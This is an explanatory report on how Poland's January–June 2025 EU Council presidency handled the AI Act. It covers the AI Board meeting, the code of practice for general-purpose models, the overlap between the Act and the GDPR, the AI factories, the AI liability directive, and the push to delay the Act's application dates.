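# Poland's 2025 presidency of the EU Council and the AI Act

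## What Poland took over in January 2025 and what it promised on AI

Poland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from 1 January to 30 June 2025, taking over from Hungary. The presidency passes to another country every six months. In the Council, ministers of the 27 member governments negotiate and adopt EU laws, in most areas jointly with the European Parliament. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, had entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The first stage, a set of bans, began in February 2025. The second, with duties for the companies behind large AI models, was due in August, about a month after Poland would hand over to Denmark.

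### What the chair can and cannot do

*Polish Presidency of the EU Council*, a brochure from Poland's digital ministry, describes the job as leading the Council's work and steering the agenda of the EU institutions. In practice, the presidency chairs most meetings of ministers, as well as the working parties where national officials go through texts line by line. It decides what is discussed and when, writes the papers that frame discussions, drafts compromises when governments disagree, and negotiates with Parliament on the Council's behalf. Countries also coordinate in groups of three, and Poland shared an 18-month programme with Denmark and Cyprus.

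The limits on the presidency matter more for the AI Act. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose an EU law, so a presidency that dislikes a provision cannot propose an amendment to it. The presidency also cannot decide anything alone, because most Council votes need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. It does not enforce the Act either. National authorities do that, along with the AI Office, a department of the Commission, which is responsible for general-purpose models.

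Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital minister, spoke for the presidency on most AI matters. After the term ended, he gave the official view of its role in a written answer to Janusz Cieszyński, an opposition member of the Polish parliament. He described the presidency as an "honest broker" with no mandate to propose substantive changes of its own (Standerski, 2025). This was a convenient answer, because Cieszyński had asked which changes Poland had proposed to the EU's plan for large cyber incidents and which of them had failed. But Standerski also reported that the Commission's draft had changed considerably under Polish chairmanship and had gained, among other things, a chapter on communicating with the public in a crisis, which suggests that a neutral chair can still influence a text considerably.

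Poland had little legislative text on AI to work on. The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February, and according to Polityka Insight's *Tusk demands that Europe not left out of Ukraine talks* (2025), a newsletter on the presidency, it contained only a few legislative proposals for Poland's term. Three of those were "omnibus" packages to simplify existing EU laws. That left Poland with softer powers, namely choosing what to discuss, in which forum and on the basis of whose paper.

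### The AI Act and its original timetable

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are those used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, or in products such as medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make sure that a human can oversee the system. Lighter rules require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or when an image is a deepfake. The Act places no new duties on most other software.

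The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and power the well-known chatbots. Providers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

University of Warsaw's *Podsumowanie prezentacji* (2025), a summary of a presentation by Standerski on the Act in Poland, lists the two dates that fell in 2025. The full timetable in the Act that Poland inherited looked like this:

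| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices, and a duty on organisations to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and the deadline for each member state to name its supervisory authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit |
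| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers |

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, such as "assess and reduce risks", and the code of practice is meant to turn them into concrete steps. The code is voluntary. A provider that follows it can cite it as evidence of compliance, and one that refuses has to show compliance some other way. The AI Office organises the work, independent experts write the drafts, and companies, academics, civil-society groups and governments comment on them. The AI Office and the AI Board then assess whether the code covers the duties in the Act, and the Commission can formally approve it. The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the code.

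Poland had no authority over the wording of the most closely watched AI document of its term. But during these six months it chaired the AI Board, where representatives of the member states advise on applying the Act.

### The minister and his deputy

The responsible minister was Krzysztof Gawkowski, minister of digital affairs, who was also deputy prime minister and the government's plenipotentiary for cybersecurity. Standerski, one of three secretaries of state under him, briefed journalists on the AI Act and took the questions on it in the European Parliament. Another deputy, Rafał Rosiński, handled the protection of children online.

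In a 2024 interview carried by Poland Insight, Gawkowski argued that digitisation "should be the focal point of the Polish presidency", since it touches everything from health to the military. On AI, he emphasised funding and computing power. In November 2024 he promised to spend about a billion złoty on Polish AI, according to Radio Lublin's *Wicepremier Gawkowski na polską sztuczną inteligencję wydamy 1 mld zł* (2024). Around the same time he welcomed plans for an "AI factory" in Kraków, a publicly funded centre that would give researchers and companies the supercomputing power to develop AI. In a release from the AGH University of Science and Technology, which runs the supercomputer there, he called the project a first step in expanding computing power for Polish AI and hoped it would help doctors diagnose diseases and bring new medicines to market faster.

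In the second week of January he went further, telling the Polish parliament that "Poland will become a European leader in building AI factories" and that the country would complete the first one that year. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports the speech and his announcement that an AI Fund would receive 4.5 billion złoty in 2025. Gawkowski called this "a huge amount of money" at a press conference (PAP, *Poland to spend EUR 1 bln on development of AI technologies*). According to Notes from Poland, the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* pointed out that most of this was EU money that Poland was going to spend anyway, and that not all of it was for AI. Polityka Insight put the public AI fund at €250 million and compared it with the €100 billion or more that President Macron hoped to mobilise for AI in France.

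He was speaking as a national minister with an industry to build, so his words reveal little about how he meant to run a Council debate on regulation. His sharpest remark on EU law that month concerned the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. Meeting European journalists in Warsaw on 15 January, he urged the Commission to apply it firmly and described the problem as one of courage, as reported in Agence Europe's *Krzysztof Gawkowski believes European Commission must “firmly” apply ‘DSA’ regulation*. This shouldn't be read as his position on the AI Act, but it contrasts with the case for deregulation that his deputy was soon making in Brussels.

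In mid-January the outgoing Biden administration capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Poland, but exempted 18 close allies. Standerski told Polish radio that Poland was using less than a tenth of its new quota but that the cap would be a problem in the long term. He later told Reuters that Gawkowski had raised the cap with the American vice-president, JD Vance, at the Paris AI summit in February.

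### "Security, Europe!"

The Polish government adopted its programme for the presidency on 10 December 2024, according to the letter accompanying *Program Polskiej Prezydencji w Radzie Unii Europejskiej* (Polish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2024). The English version (Polish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2025) uses the motto "Security, Europe!" and divides security into seven dimensions: external, internal, information, economic, energy, food and health. Russia's war against Ukraine dominates the opening pages, which also present regulation as an economic problem. The government calls the "dense network of EU regulations" a growing burden on companies and promises to promote less bureaucracy.

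Digital policy shares a chapter with transport and energy. The digital section begins with cybersecurity and a promise to update the EU's plan for coordinating its response to cyber crises. In a short paragraph on AI, the presidency promised to promote stronger AI research, development and competence centres across the EU, and to support EU activities for entrepreneurs who introduce disruptive technologies. It also said it was important to assess the economic and social impact of AI and to support "smooth market adaptation to regulatory change". The AI Act is not named in the digital section, and this phrase is the closest reference to it.

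A commitment a few lines later turned out to matter more. The presidency promised to hold a discussion on regulatory burdens and on how efficient "the numerous new digital regulations" were. It wanted to cut administrative work for businesses, especially smaller ones. Its one concrete idea was a single point for reporting cyber incidents, so that a company would not have to notify several authorities under several laws, including the EU's data protection regulation. In the chapter on competitiveness, the presidency also promised to simplify EU rules and remove requirements that are unnecessary, inconsistent or excessively bureaucratic. Neither passage singles out AI, but both could cover it.

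AI also plays a small part in other chapters. The presidency planned Council conclusions, which are political statements without legal force, on using AI in research. It also planned conclusions on satellite observation of the Earth as part of space policy, with attention to AI algorithms for security and crisis management. On copyright, it promised only to continue analysing how AI affects the law. The Council of the EU's *The 18-month programme of the Polish, Danish and Cypriot Presidencies* is even vaguer. The three countries wanted investment in AI, a leading EU role in global AI rules, and attention to AI's effects on work. They did not mention the AI Act either.

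The ministry's brochure gives a different impression. In it, the Polish government lists four digital priorities: cybersecurity, AI and other digital technologies, the consistency and implementation of digital regulations, and digital relations with countries outside the EU. Under the second, it names implementing the AI Act and helping to draw up a new European AI strategy as central to the presidency's work on AI. Under the third, it promises systematic reviews of countries' progress in implementing digital laws, again to reduce burdens on business. Polish Radio's *Cybersecurity among Poland's EU presidency priorities* (2025) quotes a ministry statement of 2 January that contains the same sentence about the AI Act.

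The gap probably reflects the different purposes of the two documents. The general programme is a plan for ten formations of ministers, organised largely around files the Council could negotiate or conclusions it could adopt, and the AI Act was no longer up for negotiation. The digital ministry was writing for people who work on digital policy, for whom the Act mattered most. Its calendar, however, gives some reason to doubt how much weight AI carried. The ministry devoted the whole informal meeting of digital ministers in March to cybersecurity. For the AI Act, it offered a Warsaw workshop on AI safety standards on 8 May and part of a June summit in Gdańsk on helping smaller companies comply with EU law.

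### From "no new rules" to "less regulation"

On 14 November 2024 Standerski told journalists that Poland's main digital priorities would be implementing the AI Act and improving cooperation on cybersecurity rules, and that Poland wanted to focus on coordination and investment rather than new regulations (Brandstätter, 2024, *AI Act, cybersecurity top Poland's priority list as Council of EU head*). Two weeks later the ministry held a conference in Warsaw on its digital priorities. According to the organisers' report, speakers on the main panel, which included representatives of IBM, Orange and a Polish employers' confederation, asked for uniform implementation across the EU so that companies could predict the rules they would face (IGF Poland, 2024).

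Poland also hoped to serve as an example. It planned to suggest to other governments an "AI Development and Safety Commission" in which the ministries for digital affairs, culture, the economy and defence would be in daily contact (Szczepanski, 2024, *Poland includes the Ministry of Culture in its AI safety commission*).

The presidency's internal planning matched what Standerski had told the press. *AI, telecom, cloud, data top Poland's EU digital priorities* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that presidency documents emphasised the harmonised implementation of existing rules, AI governance and industrial policy, with a series of strategic discussions to follow. On 14 January the presidency brought its first AI paper, on AI factories, to the Council's telecommunications working party, according to Agence Europe's *Polish Presidency of EU Council details its vision of actions*. The paper dealt with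 computing power rather than the AI Act.

Two weeks later Standerski appeared before two committees of the European Parliament on consecutive days. On 28 January he joined the economy minister and a deputy finance minister before the internal market committee. The European Parliament's *Polish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities* (2025) lists the application of the AI Act among the items he presented, along with the March cybersecurity meeting, the AI factories and a coming EU strategy for putting AI to use. Members asked him about cutting reporting duties and about implementing the AI Act and the platform law in view of relations with the United States. Several also asked about the need for a law on AI liability.

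The next day, Standerski shifted his emphasis before the industry committee to cybersecurity, shared investment in AI and simpler rules for start-ups. Stieffatre's *Polish Presidency of EU Council believes European technological leap forward is possible* gives the fullest account, and describes him calling for "massive support" for AI and a common strategy for AI, cloud services and telecommunications. Damian Boeselager, a German Green, and other members wanted concrete action on Europe's technological independence. Standerski answered that Europe had to deregulate and agree on a strategy, and do both quickly. That message suits an industry committee, so the contrast with the day before may reflect the audience as much as any change of mind.

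In November he had argued against adding to the rules, but by February he openly wanted fewer of them. At a discussion hosted by CEPA, a think tank in Washington, he listed the presidency's two central aims as "Less regulation, more investment." He told the audience that Poland had pushed the Commission in this direction and that the two were already "on the same page".

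## How the presidency handled the AI Act's implementation, January to May 2025

The AI Act was in force and had to be applied, even as Standerski talked of deregulation. From January to May, officials rather than ministers did most of this work. On 14 March the presidency brought together the Council's data protection and telecommunications experts to discuss how the Act fits with EU privacy law, and on 24 March Poland chaired a meeting of the AI Board.

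### The AI Board meeting of 24 March

The AI Board met in Brussels in March 2025. Hungary's representative had chaired the previous meeting in December, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024). The minutes of the March meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), list 26 member states as present, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The minutes describe governments' concerns but almost never name the country that raised them, and they contain no Polish position. At the end of the day, one member raised the level of detail in the minutes, and the Board agreed that anyone who wants a position recorded has to ask for it while speaking.

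The day began with a roundtable on national authorities. Each country had until 2 August to name the bodies that would supervise the Act, and the Commission had surveyed governments about their plans. Members said they were short of resources and had trouble finding technical experts. Authorities need such experts to read a hiring system's documentation and test the system, for instance. Governments had made the same complaint ten days earlier and said that demand for these experts exceeded supply.

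Several members also said that the Act would not work well without harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that spell out in detail what a law requires in general terms. A company that follows a standard recognised by the EU is presumed to comply. Without one, a company has to decide for itself how accurate a high-risk system or how good its data must be, and the regulator has no agreed measure for checking that decision. The Board put standardisation on the agenda for its next meeting.

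Members also asked for guidance on notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, and on the national authorities that appoint them. They wanted countries to coordinate their penalties too. The AI Office agreed to work on guidance for both.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, presented her forthcoming plan for AI investment, and the AI Office's safety team then gave a briefing on recent technical developments. The minutes do not mention any specific model, capability or risk from the briefing, and record only "a keen interest" among members in working more closely together on AI safety. This is thin evidence, but the interest makes sense because the AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models, and national officials depend on it for much of what they know about those models.

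In the day's most concrete agreement, the Board adopted by consensus an AI Office proposal to work with governments on explaining the Act and helping companies comply. Each country was to nominate a contact point. Members asked for clear, accessible guidance and for the Act to be interpreted the same way across the EU. Although the agenda item had "simplification" in its title, the minutes cover only better explanation of the rules and contain no proposal to change them.

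Poland's role in this was procedural. Its representative introduced the agenda items, gave the floor to the Commission, put decisions to the Board and summed up. One of those decisions was to postpone answering two European Parliament committees whose secretariats had asked to attend as observers.

### The code of practice

The experts drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models published a first draft in November 2024 and a second in December, both before Poland's presidency began. The third was due in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This draft changed the section on model transparency in particular.

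Board members welcomed the progress and the recent changes to the third draft. Several asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. In the minutes, this request follows the remarks on the code, but it may also have concerned the Commission's guidelines, which came up under the same item. In response, the AI Office scheduled an online technical briefing for 3 April, where members could discuss the draft. By then the text had been public for more than three weeks, and the deadline for the final version was a month away.

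Poland had little, if any, visible influence on the code's wording. Governments were one of several groups commenting on the code until the finished text went to the Board for assessment. As chair, Poland could give them a forum to complain about the consultation, but it could not reopen a chapter or extend a deadline.

The experts missed the 2 May deadline for the final code, which appeared only in July, after Denmark had taken over the presidency. Companies' duties were still due to start on 2 August, so the delay left them less time to prepare.

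### One AI system, two laws

The presidency had more freedom in the Council's working parties, where it chose the subject and wrote the paper. For the 14 March meeting, it chose the overlap between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs almost any use of personal data in the EU. AI developers often need large amounts of such data, so many have to follow both laws.

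The presidency set out five questions in its discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Joint discussion on the application of the GDPR and the AI Act* (2025):

1. What problems will the authorities face in applying both laws?
2. What problems will companies face, and how could governments lighten duties that resemble each other?
3. How will each country get its AI and data protection authorities to cooperate?
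4. What would make that cooperation easier, including at EU level?
5. How can both authorities take part in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under supervision?

Governments answered at the meeting and in writing, and the presidency circulated a summary on 25 April, the Council of the EU's *Main takeaways from the debate on the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025). Most governments began by noting that the two laws work differently. The GDPR protects people whose data others use, and it applies whenever there is personal data. The AI Act works more like the safety rules for toys or lifts. It sets requirements for a product based on how dangerous it could be, whether or not it uses personal data. Some governments warned that a system could therefore comply with one law and breach the other.

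Suppose a bank buys software to score loan applicants. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the software company has to meet the Act's strictest requirements. If the company trained the system on old loan files, it used data that customers had provided to get a loan, and the GDPR restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. The company would have to show that training an AI system is compatible with the original purpose, or find another legal basis such as consent.

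The bank itself must complete two assessments before it scores the first applicant. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, which describes what the bank will do with applicants' data, explains why this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to applicants and the bank's safeguards against them. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes how and how often the bank will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong.

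Much of the work in the two assessments is the same. The AI Act says the second should complement the first, so the bank does not have to start from nothing, but some governments still expected duplication. There was also concern that if the two were merged too closely, a bank's lawyers, who know data protection well, might give it more weight than, say, the risk that the system discriminates against some applicants. One suggestion was to examine whether the GDPR method is suitable at all for assessing effects on other rights.

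Even after completing both assessments, the bank and its supplier could satisfy one regulator but not the other. The system might be accurate, well documented and properly supervised, but trained on loan files that the supplier had no right to reuse. Or the data might have been used lawfully, but the bank's staff might have no real way to oversee the system. Some governments also raised the possibility that a company could break both laws with the same action and face penalties under each.

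Many of them wanted the Commission to publish guidelines on how the laws fit together, including how a company could reuse documents from one assessment in the other. They suggested standard templates, worked examples and a single impact assessment that would satisfy both laws. They broadly agreed that each country needed a formal way for its authorities to cooperate, such as a joint task force. Some also proposed that data protection authorities enforce the AI Act. The Commission replied that each country was free to choose.

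Governments wanted data protection authorities involved in sandboxes from the planning stage, so that a company would get advice on both the AI Act and data protection law before building too much. The two assessments could then be done together, with guidance from both regulators. The Act required every country to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. A few already had one, but most were still developing or preparing theirs, and some pointed out that sandboxes take considerable resources.

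Much of what governments asked for was already under way. The Commission told them that it was preparing guidelines on the AI Act and other EU laws, as the Act requires, and a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, was also working on guidelines. The presidency added a shared list of problems from the people who would have to deal with them. It ended its summary by calling for "a smooth and simple application of the AI Act" and for work to identify where legal uncertainty was holding back AI. The subject stayed on the Council's agenda. The Austrian Parliament's *Main takeaways from the debate on the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2025), a register of Council documents, lists a further paper on the GDPR and other digital rules in June and one on easing GDPR burdens in October.

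### Computing power and the cloud

The presidency handled investment the same way, with a discussion paper, a debate and a summary for the Commission. It started with AI factories on 14 January. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper* (2025), the EU and national governments had mobilised close to €2 billion for these publicly supported computing centres and had selected seven proposals involving 15 countries. The presidency asked what the centres needed to succeed, how countries could cooperate on them and how the centres could help start-ups grow.

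Most governments that spoke named supercomputers suited to AI, access to data, and skilled staff. According to the Council of the EU's *Main takeaways from the debate on AI Factories* (2025), governments wanted companies to have access even to centres that their own country does not host or finance. They also wanted the same state aid rules at every centre, so that a start-up's subsidy would not depend on which one it used. Ideas for start-ups included subsidised computing time and a reserved share of capacity. Governments also asked for regulatory sandboxes and "safe harbors" in which companies could experiment.

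The presidency turned this into seven recommendations for the Commission. They probably changed little, since computing power, data and talent were already the programme's stated aims, but the requests on access and state aid were more specific. A second paper, the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on AI in public administration* (2025), went to the same working party on 28 January.

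In the third and most pessimistic paper, the Council of the EU's *Boosting Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2025), the presidency put EU data-centre capacity at 8.3 gigawatts, against 25 in the United States. It said that European providers' share of their home cloud market had fallen from 27% in 2017 to 13% in 2022, and that no facility in the EU was large enough to train the largest models. Permits for a data centre took more than 20 months on average, and construction took another one to two years. Many of these figures come from consultancies, property agents and market-research sites, and one footnote link carries a ChatGPT tag, so they are better read as rough estimates.

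The presidency asked governments how to speed up permits, spread new data centres more evenly across the EU and keep critical uses on "sovereign" cloud services. It had summarised the debate by 25 April (Austrian Parliament, *Main takeaways from the debate on Boosting Cloud and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This work led slowly towards legislation. Denmark brought the planned law back to the working party in September (Council of the EU, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2025), and the Commission formally proposed it in June 2026 (European Commission, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

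### Liability, research and space

The Polish presidency said in its work programme, *Arbeitsprogramm der polnischen Ratspräsidentschaft*, that it would "be ready to continue work" on the unfinished AI liability directive. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems. Victims often cannot prove what went on inside a system, so the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the damage unless the company proved otherwise.

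The proposed AI Liability Directive was in trouble before Poland's presidency began. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that at a Council meeting on 11 November 2024, a large share of governments saw no added value in the proposal, and that France, Italy and Denmark were the most determined to stop it. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president had criticised EU regulation. *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) allows that American pressure may have played a part but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor.

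Members of the European Parliament had asked Standerski about AI liability two weeks earlier. The Parliament's legal affairs committee kept working on the file after the announcement, but in May its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, notes Poland's interest in continuing but mentions no Council talks during its presidency. With so many governments opposed and the Commission planning to withdraw the proposal, the presidency had little to negotiate. The Commission formally decided on the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

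Poland delivered the two sets of conclusions it had promised on research and space, and ministers approved both on 23 May (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Research and space), 23 May 2025*, 2025). In the research conclusions, *Towards an EU Strategy on Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Council of the EU, 2025), they noted that the EU had no dedicated policy for bringing AI into science. They said the Commission's planned strategy should include training for researchers, fairer access to computing power, and a way to monitor how AI affects scientific work. They also pointed out that the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

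The Council of the EU's space conclusions, *Use of satellite data, in particular from Earth Observation constellations* (2025), cover the use of satellite data in emergencies such as floods and wildfires, where AI can identify areas at risk faster than people can. They are more favourable to regulation than much of what the presidency said elsewhere. Ministers look forward to "the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act" in this field and insist on testing and validation, partly because of the danger of faked satellite images.

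### AI's share of the calendar

By 2 June the presidency had held 23 events on digital policy and planned another six, according to the Council of the EU's *Overview of Presidency events in the field of telecommunications and digital* (2025). Eight of the 29 were mainly about cybersecurity and three were about AI. Two of those three were AI Board meetings, on 24 March and 30 June. Poland organised them with the AI Office, and any presidency would have chaired them.

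The other was a workshop in Warsaw on 8 May about international cooperation on AI security standards. The digital ministry had earlier advertised it as a workshop on AI safety standards. Polish uses the same word, *bezpieczeństwo*, for "security" and "safety", which may explain the change.

Counting events is a crude measure because it leaves out the working-party debates, where Poland did most of its work on AI, and because some of the conferences on data and public services probably covered AI too. But the list also leaves out the informal meeting of digital ministers in March, the only time Poland had them together and could choose the subject freely, and it chose cybersecurity.

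## How a delay of the AI Act reached ministers, April to June 2025

Standerski called for "less regulation" in February. On 20 March 2025 the European Council, the meeting of the EU's heads of state and government, called for the cost of administrative burdens to fall by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms. The presidency cited these targets, and possible savings of €37.5 billion, in the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), the note that later brought a delay of the AI Act before ministers. The targets applied to EU law as a whole, but they gave Poland a good reason to ask which digital rules cost companies the most.

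### A roundtable with industry

The presidency put that question to industry on 10 April, at a "high-level roundtable" on simplifying digital rules with Commission officials and business associations. In a footnote to the note, it named 13 of the associations, including BusinessEurope, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the telecoms association Connect Europe and the European Data Centre Association. One of the 13, the European Digital SME Alliance, specifically represents small technology firms. None of the 13 is a consumer organisation, trade union or digital rights group.

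The presidency also drew on the March debate among governments about the AI Act and the GDPR, and on a survey of member states about digital tools for complying with EU law. It mentioned detailed contributions from "numerous organisations" without naming them, so some civil society groups may have written in. But almost all the ideas it passed on were about making compliance easier or cheaper, and it closed by asking future presidencies to hold regular roundtables with "industry representatives". Citizens Network Watchdog Poland's *Attempts to delay the AI Act are a threat to democracy* later complained that the EU was preparing changes without real public consultation or input from civil society. The complaint was about the whole simplification effort, but the guest list of 10 April fits it.

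### The note of 2 June

The presidency circulated its ten-page note four days before the ministers met. Much of it is a table of problems and remedies that covers cybersecurity and data as well as AI. Stakeholders had three main complaints about the AI Act. They found its risk-based approach hard to interpret. They saw a conflict between the EU's wish for more AI development and the GDPR's limits on using personal data. They also complained that some companies faced demanding deadlines under two laws, such as the AI Act and a separate directive on resilience in the case of critical infrastructure.

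Stakeholders also complained about differing assessment cycles for companies that use algorithms to assign work, such as delivery platforms. According to the presidency, the EU's Platform Work Directive requires these companies to assess a system's effects every two years once it is in use, while the AI Act requires a yearly risk assessment beforehand. Aligning the two cycles, as stakeholders wanted, would be a modest change.

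They asked for small firms to have more exemptions or lighter routes to compliance for high-risk systems. They also wanted companies and public administrations to be able to test these systems in sandboxes before having to comply in full. A common digital platform would help national regulators cooperate on the sandboxes and publish what they learned.

Stakeholders made several suggestions about conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Makers of hiring software usually do this check themselves, while medical devices often need an outside body to do it. The suggestions included vouchers to help small firms pay, compliance services that several firms could share, and a questionnaire that would assign a system to one of four risk levels and advise the company on improvements.

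They also suggested waivers or a faster procedure for high-risk systems that are simple and sell in small numbers. A simple program that ranks job applicants for a few employers can still reject people unfairly, and under a waiver its maker might never have to check it. Another suggestion was to legally require all regulators and the Commission to consider how their decisions affect competitiveness, innovation and growth. An authority deciding whether to order a discriminatory system off the market would then have to consider the effect on innovation.

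The presidency listed the option that made the headlines, reusing the "stop-the-clock" mechanism, in one row of the general part of the table, not in the part on the AI Act. The mechanism postpones the dates on which adopted rules start to apply without repealing them, and the EU had just used it for its laws on sustainability reporting and due diligence. Technology laws could also be postponed "if compliance tools like standards are not available", and the presidency named the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. It did not specify how long a delay would last, which provisions it would cover or who would decide that a tool was missing.

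### Whose proposal was it?

The press treated the delay as Polish policy. On 3 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* that Poland "has proposed delaying" the Act's dates. On the day of the meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that Poland would "formally propose" the mechanism, which they strongly supported.

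A presidency cannot formally propose an amendment to the Act, and Poland's had labelled its list of proposals as stakeholders' input "offered for further analysis". *Ideas to simplify EU digital rulebook put to law makers*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also traces the proposals to industry. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025) list the presidency's note as one of 15 items under "any other business" and record only that the Council "took note" of it, the same wording they use for an update on roaming in Ukraine and Moldova.

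But it is difficult to see Poland as a neutral messenger, because the presidency chose whom to invite, which of their ideas to repeat and when to put them before ministers. It wrote that the ideas "should be recommended" and ended the note with a call for faster simplification. Standerski went further during the public session on 6 June, when he "promoted" stopping the clock for parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*.

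Others had considered a delay before Poland did. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application* recounts reports from May that the Commission might postpone some provisions. Poland brought an idea already circulating among lobbyists and officials into a public meeting of ministers, where governments could respond and the commissioner had to answer.

### Ministers in Luxembourg

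Cybersecurity again came first at the Telecommunications Council on 6 June. Ministers adopted the updated plan for large cyber incidents, approved conclusions on resilient networks and discussed satellites. Gawkowski's statement in the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 June 2025* (2025) is about the cyber plan, which he called "an important priority of the Polish presidency", while Standerski made the case on the AI Act.

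Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, was cautiously open to a delay. She told ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that she also warned that the discussion had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage. A company that expects the deadline to move has less reason to spend money on meeting it.

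The largest request came from Czechia, whose deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted a two-year postponement. Andrews reports that he wanted it for everything not yet in force, while heise's *AI Regulation* reports that he wanted it only for some parts. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open to reviewing" the deadlines because companies still lacked the standards they needed.

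Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simpler rules but not deregulation, and pointed to sandboxes as a way to help companies comply. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said. Denmark's Caroline Stage Olsen, whose country was about to take over the presidency, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules and for reform of the GDPR, according to heise.

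Most governments said nothing at the meeting, so it does not show whether a majority wanted a delay. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules*, explained two weeks later that they had not had time to agree a position on such a sensitive matter. The note had come only four days before the meeting.

At the press conference afterwards, Virkkunen said that the Commission would not retreat from the Act's main objectives and that she expected the code of practice within weeks. Pinsent Masons reported that she also promised to deliver guidelines and standards before the provisions they support took effect. That same day the Commission opened a consultation on high-risk systems. It was considering changes to how the Act classifies these systems and what it requires of the companies that make and use them, so a later date was only one of the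 changes under discussion.

### Delay, but only on conditions

Standerski explained his position most fully on 11 June, in an interview with Bertuzzi (2025) titled *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He said the member states he had heard from wanted "enforcement under some conditions" rather than a freeze of the Act. Their condition was that the tools companies need to comply should exist by the time the duties start. These tools were technical standards for high-risk systems and the code of practice for general-purpose models. Without the code, he asked, "how should we introduce general-purpose AI in our countries?"

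This went further than the Commission's internal discussions, which had so far concerned only the high-risk rules. It also overstated the similarity between the code and standards, because following the code, unlike following a recognised standard, does not create a presumption of compliance.

Standerski saw a danger in his own idea, because companies help to write the technical standards and a postponement could encourage them to slow down. He described two extremes in the debate. Some people believed that the rules would never apply if the start date depended on conditions. Others believed that "nothing will change" after a postponement of, say, six months.

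Both objections have some force, and each of the demands was open to one of them. The technology lobby CCIA Europe wanted a pause until "all the missing elements are in place", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. Such a pause has no fixed end date and gives companies little reason to hurry. The two-year delay Czechia wanted had an end date but no guarantee that the standards would exist by then. A delay that ended when a set condition was met, and no later than a fixed date, would answer both objections. Standerski did not suggest this in the interview and said only that the matter needed "long discussions".

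He also cared more about consistent application than the headlines about a pause suggested. The worst case, he said, would be 27 countries applying the Act in 27 ways. To prevent this, Poland wanted regulators from several countries to run sandboxes jointly, so that they would come to understand the rules in the same way. He also wanted more money for the AI Office in the next EU budget. He said it was "not the time to go back to 2020", before the EU had an AI Act.

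### Why a new law could not come in time

Standerski acknowledged that timing was a problem for his conditions. The duties for general-purpose models were to start on 2 August 2025, 52 days after the interview, but governments did not expect the Commission's simplification bill until the last quarter of the year. The Commission submitted it on 19 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). By then the duties had applied for more than three months, and Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate the text.

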